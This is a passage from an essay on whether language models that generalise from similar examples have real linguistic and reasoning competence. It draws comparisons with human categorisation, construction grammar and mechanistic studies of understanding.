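If exemplar theories of human categorisation are right, finding the same process in a language model does not show that the model's competence is less real than a person's. Hofmann and colleagues cite evidence that analogy can fully explain how people choose between the suffixes -ity and -ness. Chollet also describes human intuition and pattern recognition as largely interpolative.

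People also make errors that look like pattern matching. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "Two", without noticing that the story is about Noah. Early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. Psychologists do not conclude from such errors that people cannot reason, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that isolated failures do not prove this about models either. A model may fail to count the letters in "strawberry", for example, because it receives the word as a few tokens and has no direct access to the letters.

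The best reply is that people can also reason without relying on similar examples. Someone who has learned column addition can apply it to numbers unlike any they have added before. Chollet classes human abstraction and logic as reasoning that is not interpolation. The comparison with people therefore weakens the deflationary argument only about tasks that people also do by example, such as choosing between -ity and -ness, and not about tasks that people do by rule and a model does only by resemblance.

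People and models may also generalise differently from examples. According to Hofmann and colleagues, people count each distinct word once, whereas GPT-J counts every occurrence, which makes its predictions worse. If a kernel fixed in advance predicts a whole pattern of errors, those errors are also harder to dismiss as lapses than a single failure would be.

### If rules are the wrong standard for language

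The third premise is that real competence requires grasping the rule. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) reject this for natural language in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*. In their view, speakers know a vast network of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function. Some are single words, and others are patterns with open slots. Unlike rules, constructions are sensitive to context, frequency and similarity.

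Speakers can use the pattern "X is the new Y" to create new sentences, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but they cannot put just anything in the slots. "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense. Combining an adjective with a noun does not follow a simple rule either. Green tea is more yellow than green, and a green light means permission to go ahead. If this is what knowing a language involves, a model's sensitivity to similar examples may be part of its competence.

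A deflationist can reply that the argument is strongest for arithmetic and logic. Weissweiler and colleagues agree that rules are crucial there and in programming languages. They say that adding code to the training data helps models with logic and mathematics, but they cite a finding that it makes models worse at some natural-language tasks. That fits the idea that the two kinds of task need different standards.

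Some inferences in ordinary language are also hard to treat as matters of resemblance. If Anne is more cheerful than Bob, then Bob is less cheerful than Anne, and a speaker who accepted the first statement and denied the second would seem to have misunderstood one of them. Weissweiler and colleagues object that the general pattern fails for sentences such as "Anne is more cheerful than careful", but that sentence compares two qualities of one person, so it does not count against the inference for comparisons between two people.

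Weissweiler and colleagues' position also gives only limited support to kernel accounts. They accept rule-like constructions as a limiting case, and a construction with open slots is more abstract than a list of stored sentences. An account based on smoothing over whole sentences would still have to explain how a speaker fills a slot with a new word.

### Mechanism and understanding

Researchers can change the stored examples or the model's internal vectors to investigate whether the model works by averaging over those examples. Whether it understands the task also depends on what understanding requires, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about that.

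In the calendar example, everyone might accept that the model compares the last two digits. Someone who equates understanding with reliable answers could still credit the model with some understanding of leap years, because it is right about 397 years out of 400. Someone who thinks understanding requires grasping why 2100 is an exception would disagree. Further experiments on the model would not settle which standard is correct.

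*François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes Chollet as calling the question of whether language models can reason "in many ways, the wrong question". He is more interested in whether they can do more than interpolative retrieval, which is a question about mechanism. *Deep Learning with Python* goes further and denies that networks understand their tasks. Supporting that claim requires an account of understanding as well as evidence of interpolation.

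*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) openly combines the two questions. It points out that knowing a model was trained to predict the next token reveals little about how it does so. It then interprets findings about internal mechanisms through a theory of understanding, and argues that models do more than retrieve memorised fragments. The findings can refute the claim that a model only retrieves, but they are evidence of understanding only for readers who also accept the theory.

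Grzankowski and colleagues' position depends less on the mechanism. They think it can be reasonable to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models if these terms are understood in an undemanding way, but they urge more caution about consciousness. On this view, finding that a model computes a weighted average would not by itself rule out that it has knowledge.

Finding that a model uses a rule would not show that it understands, either. The small transformer that adds modulo 113 uses a trigonometric procedure, but it was trained only to produce the answers to such sums, and it cannot count objects or explain what a remainder is.
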